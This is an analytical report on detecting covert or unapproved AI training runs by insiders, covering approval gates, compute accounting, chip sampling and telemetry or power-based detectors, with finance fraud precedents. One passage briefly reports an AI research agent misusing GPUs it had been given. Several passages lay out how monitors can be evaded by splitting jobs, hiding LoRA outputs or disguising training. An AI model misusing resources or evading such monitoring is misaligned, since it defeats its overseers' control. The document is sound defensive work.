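The obvious rule is to send large jobs to a person for approval and let small ones through. Published traces give a good idea of which jobs this would catch. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters, a general one with 16,000 GPUs and one for computer vision with 8,000. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) covers a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used to adapt language models for medicine.

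| Cluster | Jobs that would go to a person | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos (Shanghai) | 256 GPUs or more | under 7% | over 96% |
| Meta, general | 256 GPUs or more | under 10% | over 66% |
| Meta, vision | 256 GPUs or more | under 10% | over 52% |
| SAKURAONE | 136 GPUs or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE | more than 32 GPUs | 13.6% | 95.4% |
| SAKURAONE | more than 8 GPUs | 23.1% | 98.2% |

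The upper limits on the share of jobs for Kalos and Meta are loose because they count all jobs larger than one eight-GPU machine (for Meta, at least that large), and jobs of 256 GPUs must be rarer. Computing is concentrated in large jobs on every cluster, though less so on Meta's research clusters, which served many kinds of work. A threshold that captures nearly all the computing on a cluster devoted to language models might miss almost half of it on another cluster.

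A size threshold is an efficient control on covert large runs. If the example laboratory had SAKURAONE's mix of jobs and required a person to approve every job above 32 chips, approvers would see 2,720 jobs a day. That is too many to consider one by one, but many would belong to the same run, and one approval could cover them all. An insider could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work into small jobs, but this is awkward when pretraining a single model, because its chips need to communicate quickly. A gate can also add up all the jobs a person or project has running.

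The covert fine-tune on 8 chips would fall below every threshold in the table, and some useful fine-tunes are far smaller. In an unofficial trial of a standard benchmark on SAKURAONE, Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, in about 28 minutes on one eight-GPU machine, using under 4 accelerator-hours. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A threshold low enough to catch this run would also catch almost every other job.

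Google's practice suggests a better rule for these cases, based on what the job can reach. The laboratory could require a person's approval for any job, however small, that can both read its most capable weights and save new ones. On the job mix assumed earlier, 18,600 of the 20,000 daily jobs are evaluations, which need to read weights but not save any. That leaves about 1,400 other jobs a day, which would group into far fewer projects. An insider could still fine-tune a model that anyone can download, but they wouldn't need the company's chips to do that.

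LoRA also weakens this rule, because its additional weights are small enough that a supposed evaluation job may be able to save them without permission to save model-sized files. To prevent this, the developer would have to make evaluation jobs write through a service that accepts only scores and transcripts, which is more work to build and would irritate researchers who want to save other things.

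### The precedent from securities trading

US financial regulators faced a similar choice between checking in advance and checking later. By 2010 some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first, a practice called "naked" access. In November of that year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to run automated checks before an order reaches the market and to reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes.

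The reasoning, which the SEC sets out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), comes down to the timing test. Trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and sent orders averaging 300 shares at $20, a delay of two minutes in noticing would give

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

One commenter proposed counting only completed trades against the limit and blocking further orders once a client exceeded it. The SEC rejected this because exposure can build up too quickly, and required brokers to count orders as clients enter them.

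The rule still lets brokers look for fraud and market manipulation after the trade, as long as they do so in good time, because these are rarely visible in a single order. The same division makes sense for training jobs. Software at launch can recognise a job that exceeds its budget or requests weights outside its approval, but recognising that a researcher has lied about a job's purpose usually takes evidence of what the job did.

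The analogy is imperfect because most trading losses of this kind are accidents, whereas an insider can study the limits and look for a way around them. Training is also slower than trading, so the SEC's argument applies mainly to small fine-tunes.

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, had no automatic stop when a software fault caused it to place millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers had to comply with the rule. The losses exceeded $460 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). According to Quimbee's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to order entry, so orders continued after it had passed its own limits. A laboratory would have the same problem if its scheduler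 did not check the approvals database before starting a job.

### What an approval covers and how long it lasts

An approval has to cover a whole training run, not a single job, because large runs often stop and restart. Kokolis and colleagues found that 1,024-GPU jobs on Meta's general cluster averaged 7.9 hours between hardware failures. At that rate, a legitimate 30-day run on 1,000 chips would fail about 90 times. Meta's scheduler also limited jobs to seven days. In Shanghai, developers took turns on call to restart pretraining by hand, sometimes at night. If each restart needed a new decision, approvers would soon approve every request without reading it.

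If an approval carries over to restarts, an insider can stop an approved run, change it and start it again. The gate should compare each restart with the previous launch and send it to a person for review if the code, data or starting checkpoint has changed unexpectedly. This will cause some unnecessary reviews, because engineers legitimately fix bugs and adjust settings in the middle of a run.

Every job also needs to carry a reference to its approval, or nobody can tell which run it belongs to. Clusters do not always record such identifiers. In the Alibaba trace, the field that identifies the workload is empty in 89.0% of the labelled records, though Alibaba may hold identifiers that it did not publish. A gate can prevent missing references by refusing any job without one.

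Budgets raise the same problem as a broker's credit limits. The earlier team's grant of 500 chips for two weeks comes to 168,000 accelerator-hours. If the gate checks only that each job is smaller than the grant, the team can run ten such jobs at once. If it deducts hours only when jobs finish, ten jobs can start before the first deduction. The gate therefore has to reserve the hours at launch, as the SEC required for orders. A developer with several clusters, each with its own gate, also has to split the grant between them or keep a shared total. In the SEC's example, a broker whose client has a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 on each.

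A drawback of reserving hours at launch is that researchers are bad at predicting how long their jobs will take. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) finds a significant mismatch between requested and actual run times in about 80% of jobs on one cluster, with a third of jobs hitting the time limit. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often request more training steps than they need and stop when the model no longer improves. A gate that reserved the full request and never returned unused hours would quickly exhaust honest researchers' budgets. Returning those hours as soon as a job ends removes most of the difference between reserved and used hours.

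No published evidence settles how long an approval should last. A reasonable starting point is the expected length of the run plus a margin for failures, with automatic expiry if the person named on the approval leaves the project. BAB's daily recheck adds a safeguard by applying new rules to jobs that are already running. Besides notifying the owner, a laboratory could cancel jobs whose approval has been withdrawn.

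### When the gate breaks, and who may override it

The developer has to decide beforehand what happens to jobs when the gate fails. Letting them all start would admit about 830 unchecked jobs during an hour's outage at the example laboratory, and an insider who can cause an outage could use it to run unapproved jobs. Blocking them all would stop research. BAB blocks by default, and Google's backup if BAB itself fails is the emergency override.

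Blocking new jobs while the approval system is down is easier to justify on a training cluster than at Google, where it might keep a broken service offline for millions of users. On a training cluster, jobs that are already running continue and new ones wait. The serious exception is a large run that crashes during the outage and can't restart. A run on 10,000 chips would waste 10,000 accelerator-hours for every hour it waits.

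Signed approvals would remove much of this problem. Lees and Chuvakin describe how each approved step in Google's process adds a cryptographic signature to the software. The signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If an approver signs the approval for a run this way, the scheduler can check a restart against the signature even when the approvals database is unavailable. However, a signature stays valid until it expires, so the scheduler might accept an approval that someone withdrew an hour before the outage. Short expiry times limit how long a withdrawn approval can still be used.

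Engineers will still need to override the gate sometimes, for instance when an approval expires at three in the morning. Google lets a single developer do this, relying on the justification and the notices. That is enough when the security team can respond faster than the harm develops. It probably isn't enough for a fine-tune of the company's best model, which might take half an hour. The laboratory could let one engineer override the gate to restart a previously approved run with the same weights and no more chips than before, and require two people for any other override.

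Leaders are the hardest people for a launch gate to control. If the chief executive can use the override alone, the gate can log the chief executive's jobs but can't stop them. Requiring a second person helps only if that person can refuse without losing their job. Sending the notice to someone outside management, such as a board member, helps only if they read it and understand what the job might be for. Neither measure applies to a run that leaders have approved, because it never needs an override.

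### How gates fail in use

Approvals tend to grow until they no longer restrict anything. The clearest evidence comes from Merrill Lynch, which paid a $12.5 million penalty over its trading limits. The SEC (2016) found that the firm had disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Its checks were running the whole time, but for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the limit on a single order was 5 million shares, some 63 times the daily volume. Other limits ran as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill Lynch cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* (SEC Actions) reports that many of the thresholds had been chosen by senior managers of the business units whose work the limits would slow down.

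The equivalent at the example laboratory would be an approval for "post-training research" on up to 2,000 chips for a year. That is 17.5 million accelerator-hours, enough for 24 covert runs of the size worked out earlier. A project lead would ask for such an approval in good faith, to avoid having to ask again. One way to keep these approvals in check is to have somebody outside the project compare each limit with the project's use over the past month, and reduce the limit when it is many times larger. Brokers have to review their controls every year and have the chief executive certify them, yet FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that fail to set thresholds of their own or to document the annual review.

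Overrides stop working as a control when they become routine. Eventus, a company that sells trading-surveillance software, summarises a disciplinary case in which a firm let users override its "soft" blocks but kept no record of when the blocks had acted or why users had overridden them. Google's written justification guards against this only if someone reads it. A security team can telephone each person involved if there are two overrides a month, but at twenty a day an insider's override looks like all the others, and the laboratory should ask what is wrong with its normal approvals.

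Refusals can also go unnoticed. On the morning of Knight Capital's failure, one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened, and according to the SEC nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. Staff could easily overlook a refused training job too, mistaking it for one of the ordinary failures that are common on these clusters. About 40% of jobs failed in Shanghai, and most of the errors were programming mistakes or oversights by users.

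Following up matters because an insider can try again. Suppose the gate wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and refusals have no consequences. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Halving the error rate to 0.5% reduces this to about 22%. Investigating refusals does much more. If each refusal gave the security team a one-in-five chance of identifying the insider and ending their access, the chance of ever getting through would fall to

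0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%

however many times the insider was prepared to try. The one-in-five figure is invented, but almost any follow-up has a similar effect, because the insider has to survive dozens of refusals to have a good chance of success.

The security team can examine some refusals less carefully than others. An expired approval or a request slightly over budget is nearly always innocent. A request for weights that the person's project has never used deserves a call the same day, and so does a series of refused requests from one person who changes the declared purpose each time.

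Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how well the gate works. A real weakness is more likely to be a specific gap, such as a forgotten approval or a type of job that nobody checks, and an insider who finds one gets through every time. Many insiders will not need to search for a gap, because they already hold a legitimate approval broad enough to cover the job they want to run.

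## Finding unapproved jobs from compute records

An insider whose approval is broad enough will get through the launch gate, but the job still has to run on the developer's chips. In compute accounting, the developer records what every job used and produced, checks that the records cover everything its chips did, and matches each job to an approval. Staff then investigate the jobs that don't match, and stop a job or seize its output if they find no good explanation.

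### What to record about each job

Much of the data needed to find unapproved jobs already exists. CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, observes that many large companies log their compute use by project. It also notes that there is no accepted standard for doing this, and that record-keeping can differ even between divisions of one company. An insider could exploit these differences by running a job wherever the records are weakest.

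A budget system needs little more than the project, the number of chips and the hours. Finding an insider takes a fuller record:

| What the developer records | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who submitted the job, and the approval it cites | Check that the approval covers this person and this job |
| Which chips it used, and when it started and stopped | Compare the log with what those chips were doing |
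| How it ended, including cancelled and failed jobs | Find runs that someone stopped after saving a usable checkpoint |
| A hash of the program | See whether the code changed between restarts |
| The weights and data it read, in copies its owner cannot delete | Look for poisoned training data |
| The files it wrote, and every later copy or use of them | Lock the output and anything made from it |

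Cancelled jobs are easy to leave out of a review because they look like waste to an accountant. A developer that reviewed only completed jobs on the SAKURAONE cluster would have missed most of the cluster's computing.

Recording what each job read also matters because it can show that a job trained on another model's outputs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) considers laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which give developers a reason to make the total look small. One loophole is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The final run can be small even though the larger model supplied most of the capability. The paper therefore recommends counting all the compute upstream of a model and producing itemised reports that an auditor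 can check.

Inside a company, too, a fine-tuning job can account for only a small part of a project's compute. Suppose a researcher uses 5,000 accelerator-hours to have a strong model write training examples, then 48 to fine-tune a model on them. A reviewer who sees only the fine-tune will underestimate the project's compute by a factor of about 100. If the records link each file to the job that wrote it, software can trace the new weights back to the jobs that produced the data and add up their hours.

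A developer looking for unapproved jobs shouldn't count all upstream compute, as the regulators' rule does. Nearly all fine-tunes start from a model that took an enormous pretraining run, so they would all look equally large. It would be more useful to count only the compute used since the last approved model.

Casper and colleagues also want accounting rules that do not discourage companies from reducing risks. A laboratory could meet this aim by not charging safety tests to a team's budget. It should still record and reconcile those jobs, or "safety testing" would become the obvious label for an insider to put on an unapproved job.

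### Checking that the records are complete

Because jobs that bypass the scheduler leave no entry in its log, the developer has to compare the log with a measure from another source. The most convenient is telemetry, the readings that chips report about themselves, such as how busy they are and how much power they draw. One day's comparison at the example laboratory might look like this, with invented figures:

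| Use on one day | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Total supply from 100,000 chips | 2,400,000 |
| Chips idle or under repair | 35,000 |
| Chips busy with no job in the scheduler's log | 25,000 |
| Jobs in the log without a valid approval | 2,000 |
| Jobs in the log with a valid approval | 2,338,000 |

The 25,000 accelerator-hours outside the log could be a large covert run that bypassed the scheduler, plus some maintenance tests. A run on 1,000 chips uses 24,000 accelerator-hours a day. The 2,000 accelerator-hours without a valid approval might come from forty jobs, most of them run by people whose approval had expired or who had mistyped its number. A covert fine-tune that used 48 accelerator-hours could be among those jobs.

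Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same approach for treaties. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the registry, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This works better for large runs than for small ones. A covert large run uses 1% of the example laboratory's daily chip-hours, so the laboratory can rule one out by accounting for well over 99% of them. A covert fine-tune uses 0.002%, and a comparison of totals is unlikely to be that exact, so only matching each job to an approval can find it.

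Telemetry is also a weak check on the people who run the monitoring software, because they may be able to alter both the telemetry and the log. An electricity meter controlled by other staff would be harder for them to falsify. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that such a meter can only narrow the amount of hidden computing to a range, because different kinds of arithmetic use different amounts of energy per operation. The measurements came from a single device's built-in sensor, and estimates for a building with thousands of devices on shared power and cooling would probably be less precise.

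Even if a meter could measure the example laboratory's computing to within 2%, which is optimistic, the uncertainty would be 48,000 accelerator-hours a day, enough to hide two large runs or a thousand fine-tunes. A power meter could still show that a cluster was running at full power on a day when the log recorded it as half empty.

Totals are more useful for ruling people out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes compute accounting for companies that rent out chips, points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on any single job they ran. The same is true of employees, so someone whose jobs came to 500 accelerator-hours last month cannot have trained a model that took 720,000. Investigators looking into a large run can therefore rule out most of the staff at once. A low total doesn't rule out small jobs, though, since 500 accelerator-hours would be enough for ten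 covert fine-tunes.

### How long reconciliation takes

Suppose the example laboratory writes its logs every hour and reconciles them once a day. When a job doesn't match an approval, a reviewer has a day to find out why, and the response team then needs up to four hours to stop the job and lock its files. The longest possible wait is

1 + 24 + 24 + 4 = 53 hours

The detection lag accounts for 49 of these hours, because nobody knows the job is unapproved until the inquiry ends. A job that starts at a random time waits on average half as long for the log and the daily reconciliation, so the typical total is about 40 hours.

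A covert large run planned for 30 days would be 7% complete when the response came after 53 hours. The insider would have used 53,000 accelerator-hours by then, enough for some useful fine-tuning of the company's best model but far less than planned. If the insider instead used 10,000 chips to finish in three days, the run would be 74% complete when the response came.

For the six-hour fine-tune, the response comes 47 hours after the job ends. The calculation also assumes that reviewers work every day. If they take weekends off, the longest wait rises to 101 hours.

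Criminals with stolen passwords can already finish before a daily reconciliation begins. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which thieves broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI models at the victims' expense, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, which is another reason not to rely on size thresholds.

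Matching records more often helps less than one might expect, because the inquiry takes up so much of the time:

| Arrangement | Longest time before someone or something acts | For a six-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reconciliation, inquiry, then response | 53 hours | 47 hours after it ends |
| Hourly reconciliation, inquiry, then response | 30 hours | 24 hours after it ends |
| Hourly reconciliation, software locks the files at once, inquiry afterwards | about 2 hours | 4 hours before it ends |

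Only a measure that acts before anyone has investigated works against the six-hour job. Locking the files is a mild measure because the job can keep running while a reviewer looks into it, but every honest researcher with a paperwork problem would have to wait for their results. An output hold does the same for all jobs, so the 53 hours delay the insider as well as the reviewers.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

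A cheaper alternative to checking everything is to inspect some chips at random. The chance that at least one inspected chip belongs to the run is

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

where N is the number of chips in the cluster, m is the number the run uses, and k is the number of inspections. Each inspection misses the run with probability 1 − m/N, and all k have to miss for the run to escape.

The formula comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to check that companies and other countries obey rules on large training runs. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights it holds in memory at random moments. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, collect the fingerprints, and ask the owner for the code, data and intermediate weights that produced them. The full formula multiplies m/N by the chance that a chip saved any fingerprint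 during the run.

Sampling works well for large runs. For a run on 1% of the chips, 300 inspections give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Shavit works out similar figures for an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which were new chips at the time. A 90% chance of catching a run the size of PaLM, a 2022 Google model that took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would require 2,980 inspections a year. The same chance of catching a projected run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 60. An insider gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more rounds in which to find the chips. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run to a hundred times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

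The inspections have to happen early in the run, though. If the laboratory spread 300 inspections over 30 days, at ten a day, it would have a 33% chance of finding the run in the first four days. If it did 300 every day, it would have a 95% chance of finding the run on the first day.

Small jobs take many more inspections to detect. For a run on 8 of 100,000 chips, a 95% chance of detection needs about 37,000 inspections. The formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, and avoiding repeats reduces the number to about 31,000, still nearly a third of the cluster. Inspectors would also have to do all of this during the six hours the job runs, or rely on a trace it left behind.

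Shavit's fingerprints would rarely supply that trace. Each chip would save one every ten days on average, so eight chips running for a quarter of a day would save 0.2 between them. The chance that they save any at all is

1 − e⁻⁰·² ≈ 18%

Inspecting every chip in the cluster would miss the job more than four times out of five. Shavit acknowledges that the plan does not apply to small-scale training.

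To find small jobs, a developer needs complete records. These are much easier for a developer to get than for a foreign inspector, because the developer runs the machines and can have its own software log every job. Staff could still test the log by picking 300 chips at random and comparing what each is running with what the log shows. If all 300 match, the developer can be 95% confident that the log is wrong for no more than about 1% of its chips.

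It can also decide which jobs receive the most demanding checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of declared jobs to confirm that they did what their owners claimed. If the example laboratory did this for 300 of its 20,000 jobs each day, each job would have a 1.5% chance of selection. This would probably miss any particular fine-tune, but an insider who ran a hundred would have a 78% chance of having at least one re-run.

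### Recognising training from telemetry and power

Reconciliation can show that a job had an approval and stayed within its hours, but not that the chips did the approved work. For example, according to Tom's Hardware, the Alibaba research agent ROME misused GPUs that its developers had already given it, so there was no unapproved job to find. A network alert exposed the misuse, and it probably would not have been triggered if the agent had used those chips for something that needed no outside connection.

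Sabotage can also happen within an approved job. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is seeking $1.1 million from a former intern whom it accuses of sabotaging its model training, according to A&O Shearman's *Increasing Insider Threats And The Importance Of AI Governance* (2024), a law firm note. The note lists significant wasted computing among the company's losses. Records of chip hours look much the same whether or not the work has been sabotaged.

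One way to check a job without relying on its approval is to test whether the chips are training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to do this using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. The approach works because training takes more energy than running a finished model. Running a model passes data through it once, while training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times the energy for the same amount of text.

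Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, covering training, the use of finished models, and unrelated work such as video rendering. They trained a classifier on the readings to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as thirty, so software could in principle flag a supposed evaluation job moments after it began to train, whereas daily reconciliation takes a day or more.

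They also ran five rounds in which they disguised training as other work and then improved the classifier. Disguise lowered detection. The hardest workloads to detect came from an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these when it had not seen that particular disguise before, and 100% once it had trained on examples of it. An insider with a new disguise therefore gets at least one attempt with better odds of going undetected.

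The result has several limits for a developer. The whole collection came to about 117 GPU-hours, slightly less than one average job at the example laboratory, and no run used more than eight GPUs. The result also depends on the insider being unable to alter the readings, which is a reasonable assumption for a researcher who can only submit programs but a weak one for an engineer who administers the machines. The 3.06% error rate could also burden reviewers with hundreds of flags a day on honest evaluation jobs.

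The most serious limit for a developer is that its clusters normally run training jobs. A classifier that detects training gives reviewers no reason to suspect a job that was declared as training. It is useful when a job was declared as an evaluation, or when a project has permission only to run models. If a team already has permission to train, reviewers would still need to see the code and data.

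The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a power meter on the building's supply instead of the chips' own readings. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts as parts of the cluster slow down or speed up, and the method tracks the drift. In tests on simulated power readings, when the operator made no attempt to hide, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

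Disguising the runs lowered detection here as well. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. By combining evidence over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In the first hour, it flagged only 44% of the runs that used the most effective disguise.

Disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality in a small-scale experiment. An insider who disguised a large covert run this way would need nearly twice the chip-hours or more, which would make the run easier to find in the compute records.

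The detection rates come entirely from simulated power readings, unlike the figures for extra compute. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but no facility-scale data were available to test it, and they built the model of ordinary AI use themselves. Other regular loads can set off the detector, including some ordinary uses of finished models.

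The simulated building also differs from a developer's main cluster because its operator claims to do no large-scale training. The run that the method must find accounts for 90% of the AI work's peak power. The method treats the smaller training runs, which each draw a little over 1%, as background. A covert run on 1% of the example laboratory's chips would be about as small as one of these background runs, and on the main cluster it would be hidden among hundreds of legitimate runs. A meter could be worthwhile at a site that exists only to serve customers, where any large training run would be out of place.

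### Investigating what does not match

A well-designed list of discrepancies is useless if the people who read it accept explanations too easily. The best-documented example of this failure is Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, who bypassed his trading limits and cost the bank about $7 billion in January 2008, according to Dark Reading's *Societe Generale Offers Findings on Breach Investigation*. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* traces his unauthorised activity back to 2005.

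Société Générale's systems had raised alarms about Kerviel's trades 93 times. Staff were too ready to accept his explanations, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a news report on the bank's internal investigation. He also forged evidence, and *Mission Green* (2008), the summary report by the bank's inspectors, records seven occasions on which he used fake emails.

International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that the inspectors concluded support staff had on the whole followed the control procedures, but the procedures did not expose the fraud until 18 January 2008. Société Générale also found that staff did not systematically check further than the procedures required. If a procedure only requires staff to ask about an alert and file the answer, they can comply with it even when the answer is false.

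Even mediocre follow-up would probably have been enough. If each of the 93 alerts had led to an inquiry with only a 5% chance of exposing Kerviel, and the inquiries had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been

1 − 0.95⁹³ ≈ 99%

Real inquiries are less independent than this because the same reviewer tends to accept the same excuse each time. Part of the benefit therefore depends on sending repeated alerts about one person to a new reviewer.

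The example laboratory should therefore check any explanation against a source that the person under investigation does not control. If an engineer describes an unmatched job as a routine test, the reviewer can look at the program and the stored copy of the data, and can call the project lead instead of relying on a forwarded message. The reviewer also needs to understand the work. Kerviel's immediate supervisor had no trading experience, and a security officer who has never trained a model could accept almost any account of why a job needed the company's best weights. A day may not be enough for these checks, so the output should stay locked until the reviewer finishes.

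The bank's checks also had gaps that a laboratory could easily reproduce. According to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, the bank did not monitor cancelled or changed trades, and it checked net positions, in which opposite trades offset each other, but not gross amounts. A laboratory that compared each project's total hours with its grant would make a similar mistake. A project that used fewer hours than planned on evaluations could use the remaining hours for an unapproved training job, and its total would look normal. Matching each job to a specific purpose avoids this.

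Most workplace frauds are smaller than Kerviel's, and they also last a long time. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Accounting Today reports that the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted less than six months and 5% more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Frauds caught in the first six months had a median loss of $40,000, against $1.12 million for those that ran past five years.

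Twelve months is twelve times as long as the covert large run. The comparison is rough, because many frauds consist of small thefts that are hard to notice, while a run on 1,000 chips occupies equipment that other teams want. Small diversions of chip time are more like ordinary fraud. The figures also cover only detected frauds, so the true typical duration is probably longer.

ACFE reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls detect fraud sooner and lose less, but this is a correlation, and well-run organisations may be better at both. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Records of compute hours will not show that a colleague was evasive about a project or asked for an odd dataset, so a laboratory should give staff a way to report such things to someone outside the project, and let reviewers compare those reports with the job records.

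### Stopping the job and seizing what it produced

When an inquiry finds that a job was unapproved, the response team has to cancel the job if it is still running, withdraw the insider's access, and lock every checkpoint and output file, all within its four hours. Cancelling and locking take minutes if someone on duty has the authority. Finding all the files takes longer, because the insider may have moved them.

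Withdrawing one login may not end an insider's access. In some of the cases that Help Net Security describes, intruders created extra accounts to keep their access, and disguised one as an internal billing tool. In several incidents, the victim had switched off its AI services before the break-in, and the intruders switched them back on. The response team should therefore check what else the insider's account changed, including new accounts, permissions and scheduled jobs, before closing the case.

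How much the team can recover depends on its records of which files each job read and wrote. Suppose the covert fine-tune ended on Monday night, and on Tuesday a colleague, in good faith, started an approved run from its weights. Locking only the original file would leave the colleague's model in use. With complete records, software can find every later job that read the file and lock those jobs' outputs too, so that reviewers can decide which to discard. Without them, the team would have to suspect every model trained after Monday.

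The team should keep the seized files and data, because they are the best evidence of what the insider wanted. Training data that rewarded loyalty to a named person would reveal far more about intent than the number of chips used. An insider with authority over the storage system could delete this evidence, so the team should store copies on a system that a different group administers.

Finally, the team has to find out whether the weights left the company before the team locked them. The storage log records who read the files, and the network log shows whether a transfer of about the same size went to an outside address. If it did, the team can do little about the copy. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

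## False alarms, wrongful refusals and the cost to researchers

Almost everyone whose files a response team locks will be innocent, because harmful training runs are rare and honest researchers make paperwork mistakes every day. A laboratory deciding how strict to be therefore has to work out how much its own mistakes disrupt researchers' work, since they will press for the removal of any control that disrupts it too much.

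### Why most alarms are false

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how rare the wrongdoing is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose the example laboratory uses the telemetry classifier, which tells training from other work by the chips' own readings, on 10,000 jobs a day that their owners declared as non-training. (That is about half of the evaluation jobs assumed earlier.) One of the 10,000 is a covert run. At the rates that Rahman and Tajdari report, the classifier catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work, so

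false alarms = 9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

chance that a given alarm is real = 0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 306) ≈ 0.3%

A classifier that is right 98% of the time thus produces about 300 false alarms for every real one. Ignoring how rare the real cases are is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied the idea to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He showed that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the main limit on such a system, and that it may have to be unachievably low for most alarms to be real.

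The general formula is

P(real | alarm) = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of jobs that are covert runs, d is the share of covert runs that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest jobs that it flags. When b is tiny, the result is close to b × d ÷ f. Raising d from 98.9% to 100% would hardly change it, but halving f would double it.

| Covert runs among the 10,000 daily jobs | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
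|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 3.06% | 306 | 0.3% |
| One a day | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| One a day | 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| One a year | 3.06% | 306 | 0.0009% |
| One a year | 0.01% | 1 | 0.3% |

The table keeps d at 98.9%, which is generous. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each job a probability of being training, and the user sets the threshold for an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more covert runs, especially disguised ones.

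The 3.06% false alarm rate also may not apply to whole jobs, because Rahman and Tajdari appear to have measured it on 30-second stretches of readings, with a new stretch starting every 15 seconds. A two-minute job contains seven such stretches. If any one of them could set off the alarm, and their errors were independent, the job would trigger a false alarm about 20% of the time, and an hour-long evaluation would almost certainly trigger one. Errors in overlapping stretches tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower, but the laboratory would still need a rule for combining all of a job's readings before raising an alarm.

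However, the classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised workloads, so ordinary jobs might set off far fewer alarms than 306. But the collection contained only 537 runs of non-training work, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate the laboratory would have 56 false alarms a day, and each alarm would have a 1.7% chance of being real.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second warning sign before a person reviews a job. Suppose 5% of honest jobs and 90% of covert runs save a file large enough to hold altered weights. Reviewers who looked only at jobs with both warning signs would see about 15 false alarms a day, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 5.5%.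 These percentages are invented, and the gain would be smaller if honest jobs that resemble training are also more likely to save large files.

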